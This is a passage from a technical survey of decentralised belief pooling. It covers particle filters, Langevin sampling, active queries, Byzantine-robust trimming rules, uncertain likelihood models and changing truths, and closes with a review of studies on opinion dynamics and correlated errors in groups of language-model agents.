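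Nedić and colleagues suggest Gaussian mixtures and particle filters as future work. These can describe beliefs more flexibly, but they are harder to pool. A Gaussian mixture can have several peaks, but raising it to the power 1/2 generally produces something that is no longer a mixture, so the agent has to fit a new one after every round of pooling. A particle filter represents a belief by a set of sample points. Two agents' points rarely coincide, and if each agent gave probability zero to everything between its own points, geometric pooling would give every position probability zero. The agents therefore have to share the same points, which brings back the grid, or turn their points into smooth curves before pooling.

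### Neural networks

For a neural network, each hypothesis is one setting of all its weights (the model's adjustable numbers, unrelated to the aᵢⱼ), which may number in the millions. An agent can't feasibly list every setting. It can't feasibly hold a full Gaussian belief either, because describing how a million weights vary together takes about 500 billion numbers. If the agent treats the weights as independent, it needs only a mean and a variance for each, or two million numbers for a million weights.

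Lalitha and colleagues combined this way of learning with variational inference to have two agents train a shared neural network. They report little to no loss of accuracy compared with a central learner that had all the data. In standard federated learning, a central server sends out a model, has some of the devices improve it on their own data and averages the results. Here the agents need no server, and they weight their averages by precision, so an agent with more informative data about a particular weight has more influence on it. However, two agents exchange information directly in every round, so the experiment doesn't show much about how the method performs in large networks where evidence takes many rounds to arrive.

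Neural networks also have symmetries like those of the clusters. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, reorders a network's weights but doesn't change its output. Agents that train separately can therefore learn equivalent models whose average works badly. This risk should be lower if the agents start from the same weights and pool often.

### Exchanging samples instead of beliefs

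Agents can avoid choosing a family of curves by drawing samples from the posterior, the belief that a full Bayesian with all the data would hold. In Langevin sampling, an agent keeps one guess and repeatedly moves it a small step towards a better fit, adding random noise each time. Over time, its guesses are distributed approximately according to the posterior, whatever the posterior's shape, although the guess may take very long to move between distant peaks.

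In the version from *A Decentralized Approach to Bayesian Learning* (2020), agents with separate, fixed data sets also average their current guesses with their neighbours' in every round. Each message is as long as a single hypothesis, so a position in the plane takes two numbers. If the agents change their step sizes on a suitable schedule, the distribution of the average guess converges to the true posterior. On three machine-learning tasks, the method performed about as well as centralised sampling. An agent can't tell from one message how uncertain the sender is, so it has to collect many samples to find out.

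Constant steps are simpler but can bias the samples. Suppose two agents' data favour 0 and 4 equally strongly, so the posterior is centred on 2. In every round, each agent averages the two guesses and adds a tenth of the distance from its own last guess to the value its data favour. Apart from the noise, agent 1's guesses settle around 1.82 and agent 2's around 2.18. Running more rounds doesn't remove this bias, because each agent's data keep pulling its guesses away from 2.

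*DIGing-SGLD* (2025) addresses this bias with gradient tracking, in which each agent also keeps an estimate of the group's average pull and follows that instead of its own. At the centre, the pulls of 0 and 4 cancel. The method works on networks whose links change, and the paper claims the first finite-time guarantees of this kind for constant steps on such networks. Its experiments cover linear and logistic regression, which are much easier than neural networks. *Decentralized Proximal Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem and lists Bayesian deep learning among the intended uses.

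### Choosing what to ask

In all these methods, agents take whatever data arrive. If they can choose their questions, they can find a continuous quantity much faster. Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries*, study agents searching for a target somewhere between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent

- finds the median of its belief, the point with half the probability on either side;
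- asks whether the target is to the left of that point, and gets an answer that is wrong with a known probability εᵢ below 1/2;
- applies Bayes' rule to its belief, then averages the result with its neighbours' old beliefs, using the linear rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues.

Suppose an agent starts with a uniform belief, the answers it receives are wrong 10% of the time, and the first answer is "left". Bayes' rule raises the density to 1.8 on the left half and lowers it to 0.2 on the right. If the agent gives itself a weight of 0.6 and its neighbours still hold uniform beliefs, the averaged densities are 1.48 and 0.52. The agent next asks whether the target is to the left of 0.34.

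An answer is most informative when the agent considers both answers equally likely, so the agent asks at the median. If 10% of answers are wrong, a lone agent gains 0.53 bits per answer on average. Halving the range of plausible positions takes one bit, so narrowing it about a thousandfold, or ten halvings, takes roughly 19 questions. With ordinary distance readings, each halving multiplies the total number of rounds by four.

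Tsiligkaridis and colleagues state that all agents' beliefs converge to the target if the network is strongly connected and every agent keeps some weight on its own belief. Their proof has three parts. First, the influence-weighted average of the agents' beliefs in any interval does not rise or fall on average, so it must converge, which is possible only if each agent's belief ends up almost entirely on one side of any given point. Second, averaging brings the agents' beliefs together. Third, the influence-weighted average of the agents' log-densities at the true target grows at a rate of at least Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢᵢ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the information in one of agent i's answers.

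The first part is doubtful because it assumes that, given everything that has happened so far, the target really is equally likely to be on either side of each agent's median. Two agents with different medians can't generally both be right about that. The third part doesn't need this assumption, but it isn't enough on its own, since a density can have a tall spike at the target that is too narrow to contain much probability.

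The simulations support convergence. Errors were averaged over 500 runs on random networks of 100 agents, in which each pair was linked with a probability of 5%. In one setting, each agent got wrong answers 45% of the time, while in the other, one agent got them only 5% of the time. In both, sharing beliefs reduced the average error and the worst agent's error in every round. The best agent did worse than it would have without sharing, because it averaged in its neighbours' poorer beliefs.

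Adding the one reliable agent greatly reduced the average and worst errors. This is less surprising given that it gains about as much information per round as the other 99 agents together. An answer that is wrong 5% of the time carries 0.71 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for one that is wrong 45% of the time. With the reliable agent, the best agent in the network did about as well as a centralised Bayesian system. Without it, the centralised system did much better, probably because linear pooling combines many weak pieces of evidence poorly.

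Bisection reduces the number of observations needed but not the size of a belief. Each question adds a step to the asker's density, and pooling passes the steps on to other agents. After 50 rounds in a network of 100 agents, a belief can have 5,000 steps, each described by two numbers. Agents could instead relay each question and its answer, which takes one position and one bit, but they would then need to know how reliable each asker's answers are, which the pooling rule doesn't require.

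Tsiligkaridis and colleagues leave open how fast the beliefs converge and whether the method works in more than one dimension. In a plane, many lines divide a belief in half, so the median no longer determines which question to ask.

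## What happens when agents lie, models are uncertain or the truth changes?

The convergence proof assumes that agents report their real beliefs and know their likelihood models exactly, and that the correct hypothesis doesn't change. When one of these assumptions fails, agents using the ordinary log-linear rule can become confident of a wrong hypothesis or take far too long to drop an outdated one.

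### One agent that lies

Suppose ten agents all hear each other and use weights of 1/10. Hypothesis A is true, and each observation adds an average of 0.1 to an honest agent's log-odds of A against B. The tenth agent ignores its data and reports log-odds of −5, a belief of 0.7% in A, in every round. The honest agents' average log-odds φ then follow

φₜ₊₁ = 0.9 φₜ + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.1,

on average over the observations. They settle at −4, a belief of 1.8% in A. Even 500 earlier rounds of honest learning, which would have brought the log-odds to about 50, offer little protection. The liar would cancel them in about 25 rounds.

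Even a moderate lie can mislead the others. If the liar reports log-odds of c for A, they settle at c + 1, so any reported belief in A below 27% makes them favour B. The liar ignores the other agents, so it holds all the influence, like the senders in a weakly connected network. If it lowers its reported log-odds by a fixed amount every round, the honest agents become certain of B.

Computer scientists use the term "Byzantine" for agents that may misbehave in any way. In the standard worst case, these agents know the true hypothesis, the network and everyone's messages. They can also coordinate with one another and send different messages to different neighbours. The honest agents know only an upper limit, f, on the number of Byzantine agents.

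### Discarding extreme reports

An agent that combines single numbers can drop the f highest and the f lowest reports before averaging. Any report that remains is either honest or falls between two honest ones, so the liars can't pull the average outside the range of the honest reports. In the example, the honest agents would all drop the −5, and their log-odds would keep growing.

With more than two hypotheses, a belief is a list of numbers, and trimming becomes harder. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, propose two rules that tolerate up to f liars in the whole network. In the first, an agent treats each neighbour's log-beliefs about the m hypotheses as a point in m-dimensional space and looks for a point that is certain to be a weighted average of honest agents' points. By Tverberg's theorem, any (m + 1)f + 1 points can be divided into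 f + 1 groups so that some point is a weighted average of each group. Since there are at most f liars, at least one group contains only honest agents' points, so the shared point is a weighted average of those.

The agent finds such a point for every possible selection of (m + 1)f + 1 reports from its neighbours and itself, then averages the results with its own log-beliefs. With 20 agents who all hear each other, nine hypotheses and one possible liar, each agent has 167,960 selections to process per round. An agent also needs at least (m + 1)f neighbours to make one selection. With 10,000 grid points and a single liar, it would need 10,001 neighbours.

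In the second rule, agents exchange log-odds for every pair of hypotheses, drop the f highest and f lowest reports on each pair, and average the rest with their own. The computation per round grows like m² n log n, and the number of neighbours an agent needs no longer depends on m. But there are about 50 million pairs of grid points, so a message takes 400 MB instead of 80 kB.

Agents can't shorten these messages to m log-beliefs, because the log-odds left after trimming may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three neighbours rank the hypotheses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with log-beliefs falling by 1 at each step. For each pair, dropping the highest and lowest reported log-odds leaves 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 1 for C against A. No single belief has all three of these log-odds. Su and Vaidya prove that agents still learn despite such cycles, because with probability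 1 the true hypothesis eventually wins all its comparisons.

Their condition for this applies to every network that can be left after removing the liars and then up to f more incoming links at each honest agent. Each such network must contain exactly one group whose members can all reach each other and hear from nobody outside it, and that group's data must identify the truth. For the first rule, the same must hold after removing up to mf links at each agent. If all agents hear each other, the second rule needs at least 3f + 1 agents. At least 2f + 1 of them must be able to reject each wrong hypothesis, since f of these may be liars and the trimming may discard the messages of f more.

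Under both rules, in every round, an agent also adds the log-likelihoods of all its observations so far, instead of only the newest. This helps the proof. The effective weights are random because the reports an agent trims depend on the data, but a running total settles close to its expected growth whatever weights are then applied to it.

Without liars, this makes beliefs in wrong hypotheses fall like exp(−Ct²) for some constant C, faster than the usual exponential decay. But an observation from round k has counted t − k + 1 times by round t, so old data outweigh new data. For two hypotheses with normal data and equal influence, this weighting lowers the error exponent to three quarters of the log-linear rule's. Errors are therefore more frequent even though beliefs fall faster, as with the rejection rates that Scala and colleagues criticised.

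### A minimum rule that tolerates liars

Mitra and colleagues avoid the geometry and the pairs by adapting their minimum rule. For each hypothesis, an agent discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' shared beliefs, then takes the minimum of the remaining ones and its own private belief. It then rescales the results to sum to 1. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours uses only its private belief. Each message still contains only m numbers.

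Because the agent takes a minimum, the result is the (f + 1)th lowest report or the private belief, whichever is lower. Liars alone can't make an honest agent reject the true hypothesis, since that would take f + 1 low reports and at most f of its neighbours lie. An agent that relies on its neighbours to reject a false hypothesis needs f + 1 honest neighbours that reject it. Since f others may be lying, it needs 2f + 1 neighbours in total to be safe.

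A designer can check a network quickly. For each pair of hypotheses, the designer marks every agent whose own data distinguish the two, then repeatedly marks any agent with at least 2f + 1 marked neighbours. If every agent ends up marked for every pair, all honest agents learn the truth. The three sensors in a line fail this test even for f = 1. None has the required three neighbours, so each would rely on its own readings alone and could not locate the transmitter.

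| Rule | Liars tolerated | Redundancy needed | Numbers per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole beliefs | f in the network | One informed group must remain after losing the liars and any mf links into each honest agent | m |
| Pairs | f in the network | The same, but with f links | m(m − 1)/2 |
| Trimmed minimum | f among each honest agent's neighbours | Marking must reach everyone, from at least 2f + 1 informed agents unless all are informed | m |

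Trimming slows the minimum rule. The guaranteed rejection rate is now the divergence of the least informative honest agent that can reject the hypothesis, instead of the most informative one. The actual rate is often higher. Suppose f is 1 and an uninformed agent hears from five informed agents, who hear from nobody and have divergences of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the best-informed neighbour lies, the second-lowest report still falls at a rate of at least 0.3, while the guaranteed rate could be as low as 0.1.

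Mitra and colleagues tested the trimmed minimum rule on nine agents and three hypotheses. Only three agents could distinguish hypotheses 1 and 2, the minimum needed to tolerate one liar. From round 20, the liar reported a belief of 0.1 in the truth and 0.45 in each false hypothesis. Agents using the trimmed minimum rule still learned the truth, but those using the linear and log-linear rules did not recover. Under those two rules, such a mild lie prevents honest agents from ever becoming certain of the truth, though it need not make them certain of a falsehood.

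All three methods require a hypothesis that is true for every honest agent. They also lose some honest agents' expertise. If only one sensor can rule out a grid point, its neighbours discard its report because they cannot tell it from a lie.

### Models learned from few examples

An honest agent can be misled by its own likelihood models if it estimated them from little data. Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, compare the problem to identifying a die. An agent rolls each of several labelled dice a few times, then gets an unlabelled die and has to work out which of them it matches.

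Suppose a sensor collected ten training examples under hypothesis A, and all ten readings were "near". If the sensor treats this frequency as the true probability, "far" has probability zero under A, and a single "far" reading rules out A for the whole network.

Hare and colleagues replace the likelihood by a ratio that takes the amount of training data into account. Let r(s) be the number of training examples under θ that gave outcome s, R their total, and k the number of possible outcomes. If the agent has made t observations since training, and c(s) of them were s, the next observation of s contributes

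u(s|θ) = [ (r(s) + c(s) + 1)/(R + t + k) ] / [ (c(s) + 1)/(t + k) ].

The numerator is the predicted probability of s given the training data and the new observations, and the denominator is the same prediction using only the new observations. The ones added to the counts come from treating every distribution as equally plausible at the start. For the sensor, a first reading of "far" now gives (1/12)/(1/2) = 1/6 instead of zero. The ratio always stays between 1/(R + k) and one more than the largest training count, which are 1/12 and 11 here.

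Each agent multiplies this ratio by the geometric average of its neighbours' beliefs and its own. All beliefs start at 1 and the agents never rescale them, so a belief is now a score that can exceed 1. After many observations, the new data far outnumber the training data. The numerator and denominator then approach the same frequency, so the ratio approaches 1 and the score stops changing.

With two possible outcomes, a lone agent's final score is R + 1 times the probability of drawing exactly its training counts from the true distribution. The table gives this score when 60% of real readings are "near", for training data that match each hypothesis perfectly:

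| Training examples | True hypothesis (60% "near") | Wrong hypothesis (50% "near") |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.00000003 |

Hare and colleagues have the agent accept a hypothesis if its score is above a threshold v, reject it if the score is below 1/v, and otherwise remain unsure. With v = 2, an agent with ten training examples of each hypothesis accepts both. With 100, it accepts the true one and is unsure about the other. More field data would not help, because the score's limit depends only on the training data and the true distribution. How to choose v is still an open question.

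The agent has to judge each hypothesis separately, because a hypothesis's score also depends on how many training examples it has. A wrong hypothesis that predicts "near" 55% of the time scores 4.8 with 100 training examples, while the true one scores only 2.8 with ten. Picking the highest score, or rescaling the scores to sum to 1, would favour the wrong hypothesis.

In a network with doubly stochastic weights, every agent's score converges to the geometric average of the scores the agents would reach alone, whereas a central system would multiply those scores. If twenty agents would each reach a score of 2.8 alone, their combined score is several hundred million, but each agent in the network still reports 2.8. Agents that know the number of agents, n, can raise their scores to the power n before applying the test. Otherwise, they will be unsure more often than the group's evidence warrants.

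With unlimited training data, a hypothesis's score goes to infinity if the hypothesis matches every agent's data exactly, and to zero if it fails to match any one agent's. The score grows like a power of t but falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the average of the agents' divergences. When no hypothesis is exactly right, this test is stricter than the ordinary rule. If the transmitter is between grid points, for example, agents with perfect models eventually reject the whole grid, while agents using the ordinary rule would still find the best grid point. Limited training data make the test more forgiving, so a nearby point can remain acceptable.

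Hare and colleagues simulated 20 agents with four hypotheses, which gave the first of two outcomes a probability of 0.6 (the truth), 0.55, 0.5 or 0.4. Each agent had up to 100 training examples per hypothesis in one setting and between 1,000 and 10,000 in another. More training data raised the final score of the true hypothesis and lowered the others. Scores can take a long time to settle. After 1,000 rounds with little training data, the largest gap between any agent's own score and its limit across 50 runs was 2.27 for the true hypothesis and 7.39 for the hypothesis closest to it.

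Linear pooling works less well here. Its final scores are at least as high as those from geometric pooling, and the difference depends on the order of the observations. In the simulation, the hypothesis with probability 0.55 could finish above 1 even though it was wrong, so a threshold that works for one rule may not work for the other.

### Why old evidence slows the agents down

If the transmitter moves, the evidence the agents have gathered about its old position counts against the new one. Suppose "near" has probability 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B. While A is true, each observation adds an average of 0.549 to the log-odds of A, which reach about 549 after 1,000 rounds. If B then becomes true, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.549 per round, so the agents need about another 1,000 rounds to get back to even odds.

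### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Adaptive social learning, which Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States*, use as a comparison for their own method, discounts old evidence. Each agent raises its belief to the power 1 − δ before applying Bayes' rule, and the agents then take geometric averages as usual. The step size δ is between 0 and 1. In log-odds,

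φᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [ (1 − δ) φⱼ,ₜ + xⱼ,ₜ₊₁ ].

This has the same effect as pooling weights that sum to less than 1. Molavi and colleagues treated the resulting permanent uncertainty as a failure to learn, but it is useful when the truth can change. If each observation adds d on average, the log-odds level off around d/δ instead of growing forever. With symmetric signals, the log-odds cross zero about 0.69/δ rounds after a change, however long the old truth had lasted.

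The price is an error probability that never goes to zero, because the agents in effect use only about the last 1/δ rounds of data. For two hypotheses with normal data and n agents who all hear each other with weights of 1/n, the long-run error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

√( n d (2 − δ)/(2δ) ).

With ten agents and d = 0.05, the trade-off looks like this:

| Step size δ | Rounds until average log-odds change sign | Lasting error probability |
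|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | 34 | 3 in 10 million |

Halving δ roughly doubles the delay, but the error probability falls exponentially in 1/δ. The best δ depends on how often the truth changes. If it switched every 100 rounds, agents with δ = 0.02 would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, even though their error probability is tiny once they have adapted. A step size of about 0.1 would work much better.

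### Tracking a truth that follows a known pattern

Agents can do better if they know how the truth tends to change. Kayaalp and colleagues assume that it follows a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Let T(θ|θ′) be the probability of moving from θ′ to θ. In every round, each agent

- updates its belief for a possible change, giving θ the new probability Σ_θ′ T(θ|θ′) μᵢ,ₜ(θ′);
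- multiplies this by the likelihood of its new observation, raised to a power γ, and rescales;
- takes the geometric average of its neighbours' results and its own.

With two hypotheses and a 10% chance of a switch per round, the first step turns a belief of 0.999 into 0.899. However much evidence an agent has collected, it never starts a round with odds above 9 to 1. Two "far" readings in a row are enough to make a lone sensor with the readings above favour B, even if it was almost certain of A.

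This first step mainly shrinks extreme log-odds, whereas adaptive social learning shrinks all log-odds by the same proportion. If the chance of a switch is 0.1%, log-odds near zero shrink by only 0.2% per round, while very large ones drop to 6.9. Agents can therefore collect weak evidence for a long time and still respond quickly to a change.

The power γ should equal the number of agents, n. The log-linear rule divides all evidence by n, which is harmless when the truth is fixed but makes agents forget too little when it can change. Suppose the combined evidence of ten agents supports odds of 1,000 to 1, which the possibility of a switch should reduce to about 9 to 1. With γ = 1, the agents would hold odds of only 2 to 1, and the first step would reduce these to 1.7 to 1. Undoing the division by ten gives odds of about 230 to 1 for the group's evidence, rather than 9 to 1.

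If every agent hears every other with weight 1/n, γ = n and all start with the same belief, their beliefs match those of a centralised system exactly. In other networks, information is partly out of date by the time it arrives. For chains that gradually forget their starting state, Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the expected KL divergence of an agent's belief from the centralised one is eventually at most

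2 √n γ λ C/(1 − κ).

C is the largest absolute log-likelihood, and λ is the larger of |1 − n/γ| and the weight matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. κ measures how much of a difference between two beliefs can remain after the first step. For two hypotheses with switching probability α, κ is |1 − 2α|.

The bound shows that better-connected networks come closer to the centralised system, but it is very loose. In Kayaalp and colleagues' simulation of ten agents with α = 0.1, the bound was about 1,000, while the measured average was 0.49. The bound also becomes infinite for a fixed truth, even though agents can learn a fixed truth from informative data.

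They compared their filter with an older one in which agents combine their neighbours' likelihoods from the previous round. The average divergence from the centralised system was:

| Agents | Filter of Kayaalp and colleagues | Older filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.59 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 8.63 |
| 70 | 1.23 | 21.29 |

The centralised system also gains data with every added agent, so the growing divergence doesn't mean that agents in larger networks make more mistakes. In a sample run, the new filter responded to changes faster than adaptive social learning with δ = 0.1. Arithmetic averaging came closer to the centralised beliefs than geometric averaging did, although it usually does worse when the truth is fixed. A smaller divergence doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions.

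Even with this filter, the agents still have a lasting probability of error, because they need new evidence to notice each switch. For two hypotheses with normally distributed data, Kayaalp and colleagues prove that each agent's error probability settles at a steady value. This value can differ between agents, and in simulations the more central agents made fewer errors. The agents' beliefs keep fluctuating and need not agree, even in a strongly connected network.

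Transition probabilities add more computation when the hypothesis set is large. A full table for 10,000 grid points has 100 million entries. If the transmitter can only stay where it is or move to one of the eight surrounding points, at most 90,000 entries are nonzero, so the first step remains manageable.

The agents also need to know these probabilities, although a rough guess removes most of the delay. A lone agent that assumes one switch in a million rounds never starts a round with log-odds above 13.8. With the "near" and "far" readings, it would need about 25 rounds to change its mind, however long the old truth had lasted.

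## Do groups of language-model agents combine beliefs this way?

Developers increasingly run several language models as agents that discuss a question, advise each other or vote on an answer. Researchers have used the theory of averaging to describe such groups, and it roughly fits some of them. But an ordinary conversation between models does not meet the conditions of the convergence theorems, and agreement between models is often much weaker evidence than it seems.

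### What a conversation supplies

The theorems assume that agents have likelihood models and explicit beliefs over a fixed list of hypotheses, that the weights stay fixed or change in a controlled way, and that new evidence arrives in every round.

Beliefs are the easiest of these to obtain. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) gives each model a multiple-choice question and treats the probabilities it assigns to each option as the next word as its beliefs. These probabilities are uncalibrated, so answers given a probability of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) instead has a separate model score the agents' texts. In both cases the researchers choose the list of options, but a free conversation has no such list.

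Weights are harder to determine. In the same study of consensus, the prompts specify how much agents should rely on themselves and on others, but agents may not follow these instructions. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Their decisions also depend on the local context, so no single response curve describes them. Once the researchers measure the response in context, they can predict how far a post will spread.

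Agents in a conversation usually start with some information but get no likelihood models and no new evidence as they talk, so DeGroot's model is a closer comparison than non-Bayesian learning.

Even DeGroot's model leaves out something important. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families argue about contested topics, and fitted several averaging models to the opinions in their posts. The fullest version without a preference for like-minded agents is

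xᵢ(t+1) = λ₁ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ₂ xᵢ(0) + λ₃ b,

where the three λs sum to 1. The second term keeps an agent attached to its starting opinion, and the third pulls every agent towards b, an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Including this pull reduced the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%.

The pull toward b can override the agents' starting opinions. If λ₂ is zero and λ₃ is 0.1, those opinions keep only 12% of their weight after 20 rounds. The group eventually settles on b whatever the opinions were, so its consensus reflects the model's training rather than the agents' information.

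In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), a rule that averages agents' opinions while keeping some weight on their starting opinions described most language models well but Mistral Large poorly. The prompt allowed the agents to take their initial beliefs into account, so the good fits may partly reflect the instructions.

### Influence depends on what an agent reads

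Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that a map of who can hear whom does not determine the weights, because a model takes in only part of what reaches it. They start from each agent's exposure to the others, wᵢⱼ, and give every agent a social power pⱼ, which is higher if influential agents see its messages. The weight that agent i actually gives agent j is then

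aᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(1/β) / Σₖ (wᵢₖ pₖ)^(1/β).

The number β is the attention width. Suppose three sources have products wᵢⱼpⱼ in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the strongest source gets more than 99% of the weight, and with β = 10, each source gets about a third.

The rest of the theory is ordinary averaging with these weights. If attention is narrow and one agent dominates, influence is concentrated in that agent and the one it listens to, so a group of any size counts as only about two independent agents. If attention is wide and links work in both directions, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours. The group then counts as n independent agents only if all n have the same number of neighbours.

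Liu and colleagues tested this mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. In one task, each agent holds a different clue, and the group needs all of them to find the right answer. When the researchers fixed the central agent's answer to a wrong option, groups of eight chose correctly 8% of the time with narrow attention and 73% with wide attention. Without the planted error, the figures were 58% and 72%. In a game where six players try to identify a werewolf who makes false accusations, accuracy rose from 0% to 87%.

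The models aren't given β. The experiment's program uses it to choose which messages enter each agent's prompt, adding sources from the highest weight down until they cover 90% of the total. The results therefore show that withholding most messages makes agents follow the source that remains, but not that a model given every message would ignore most of them.

In another of their examples, agents do better than averaging. A team has to choose between three refuges after a chemical spill. An agent with no clue of its own at first sees only the central agent's message and wrongly picks Maple Lodge. With wide attention, it also learns that the road to Maple Lodge has washed out and that Cedar Station has a working radio, and it correctly picks Cedar Station. The three messages it read favoured different refuges, with displayed weights of 0.42 for Maple Lodge and 0.29 for each of the others,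 so a weighted average of these choices would have favoured Maple Lodge. The agent could do better because the messages included reasons, which a belief leaves out.

Liu and colleagues tested the averaging formula directly by having agents estimate a number from noisy private signals. The formula's weighted average of the initial signals explained 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average. This is good evidence that unequal weights matter, but a plain average is a weak baseline. A fairer test would compare the formula with DeGroot averaging that uses the weights of the visible network.

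They also report that real agents stayed within a proved bound on their distance from the theory in all 254 settings where the bound applies. This adds little, because they calculated each bound from the largest deviation in the same run, so the result follows from the algebra.

The formula suggests a remedy for herding. Each source is assigned a divisor that rises when the weights it receives add up to more than 1, and agents divide the weight they give the source by that number. Repeated adjustment makes the weight matrix doubly stochastic if the links allow it. With narrow attention and the planted error, this raised accuracy in the groups of eight from 8% to 67%. In the werewolf game it helped less in larger groups, with 55% accuracy for six players and 24% for sixteen. Under classical averaging, groups would eventually fail at both tasks because the agent that never updates holds all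 the influence, but these discussions lasted only four or five rounds.

When agents debated questions without hidden clues, reading more messages raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%. With Llama-3.1-8B and no planted error, reading more messages lowered accuracy on the clue task from 55% to 33%.

### Beliefs inside the model

In *Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026), agents exchange internal representations instead of text. A language model normally picks one next word, or token, and feeds the list of numbers that represents it back in as input. Here the model feeds back a mixture of the representations of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, those are their weights in the mixture. An agent's "belief" is a block of 384 such mixtures.

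In each cycle, every agent reads the problem, its own block and the other agents' blocks, and generates a new block. It then revises this block once on its own. The agents stop and vote once their majority answer has stayed the same for two cycles, or after 16 cycles.

Yao and colleagues tested groups of four agents, all copies of the same model with different one-sentence personas. They used four small models and eight sets of questions. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B answered 44.9% correctly with the method, 34.3% with the best rival method that also works with internal representations, and 53.0% with a text debate. The method beat text debate in 10 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, tied in 3 and did worse in 19. Its main advantage over debate is that agents write less text.

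These blocks are not beliefs in the theory's sense because they don't assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses. The agents also combine them by running the whole language model, not by averaging. The blocks can stop changing even when the agents disagree. In one example with four agents, this happened with three answering "yes" and one "no". Yao and colleagues do not assume that classical convergence guarantees apply, and they warn that a stable answer can be wrong. More agents or more cycles did not consistently improve accuracy, but longer blocks did.

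### Beliefs outside the model

A designer can instead handle belief updating outside the language model. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) stores each agent's belief as a number in an ordinary program. One language model turns this number into a spoken comment. Another reads the comment and returns a score e between 0 and 1 for how strongly the comment supports one of two positions.

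The listener keeps two counts, α and β, like the counts of heads and tails in the coin example, and its belief is α/(α + β). After each comment, the program sets

α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e and β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + 1 − e.

A larger starting total κ = α₀ + β₀ makes an agent slower to change its belief, and a γ below 1 makes it gradually forget what it has heard. If an agent starts at 0.5 and hears a comment that scores 0.9, its belief rises to 0.7 with κ = 1 but only to 0.52 with κ = 16.

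Akbar and colleagues had 20 agents discuss a transport question in a fictional town, with each agent hearing all the others. When some agents were stubborn and γ was 0.7, final beliefs closely matched the theory for all four models tested, with R² between 0.93 and 0.99. Because the program imposes the theory's update rule, the experiment mainly tests whether beliefs are preserved when translated into language and back.

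They survive less well when nobody is stubborn. The agents' average belief started at 0.50, and averaging predicts a consensus near that value. The groups ended at these beliefs instead:

| Model | Final consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The differences come from small errors in expressing and reading opinions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, a belief of 0.35 typically reached listeners as 0.24, while beliefs on the other side came through almost unchanged. Such errors add up because they are in the same direction every round. The GPT models exaggerated beliefs on both sides, so their errors mostly cancelled.

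The layer also treats every comment as new evidence. In the version without forgetting, an agent that hears 19 others for 20 rounds adds 380 to its counts, as if it had made 380 observations, although nobody has observed anything about the town. Akbar and colleagues prove that this version always leads to consensus on a connected network. The consensus comes from what the agents have told each other, and the proof gives no reason to think it is correct.

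### When an aggregator feeds beliefs back

A system that learns from the whole population can also repeat people's opinions back to them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI aggregator to DeGroot's model. The aggregator has no data of its own. In every round, it mixes its previous output with a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and people mix its output into their own averages.

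The population still reaches a consensus, but the aggregator changes everyone's influence. Suppose three people weigh each other equally, so each has an influence of 1/3. An aggregator then draws 80% of its training weight from person 1 and 10% from each of the others. If everyone gives the aggregator a weight of 0.2 and it replaces half of its output in each round, person 1's influence rises to 0.47 and the influence of each of the others falls to 0.27.

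Acemoglu and colleagues also study two groups that mostly talk among themselves. They look for training weights that improve the consensus across a range of segregation levels and degrees of reliance on the aggregator. If the aggregator updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no such weights exist, because it keeps training on opinions it has already shaped and no later evidence arrives to correct the distortion.

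### How much is agreement worth?

Language models often learn from similar data, and copies of one model share everything they learned. Their errors may therefore coincide. If k agents' errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models, gives the number of independent agents they are worth:

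k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Three studies from 2026 measured this number:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same items were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.
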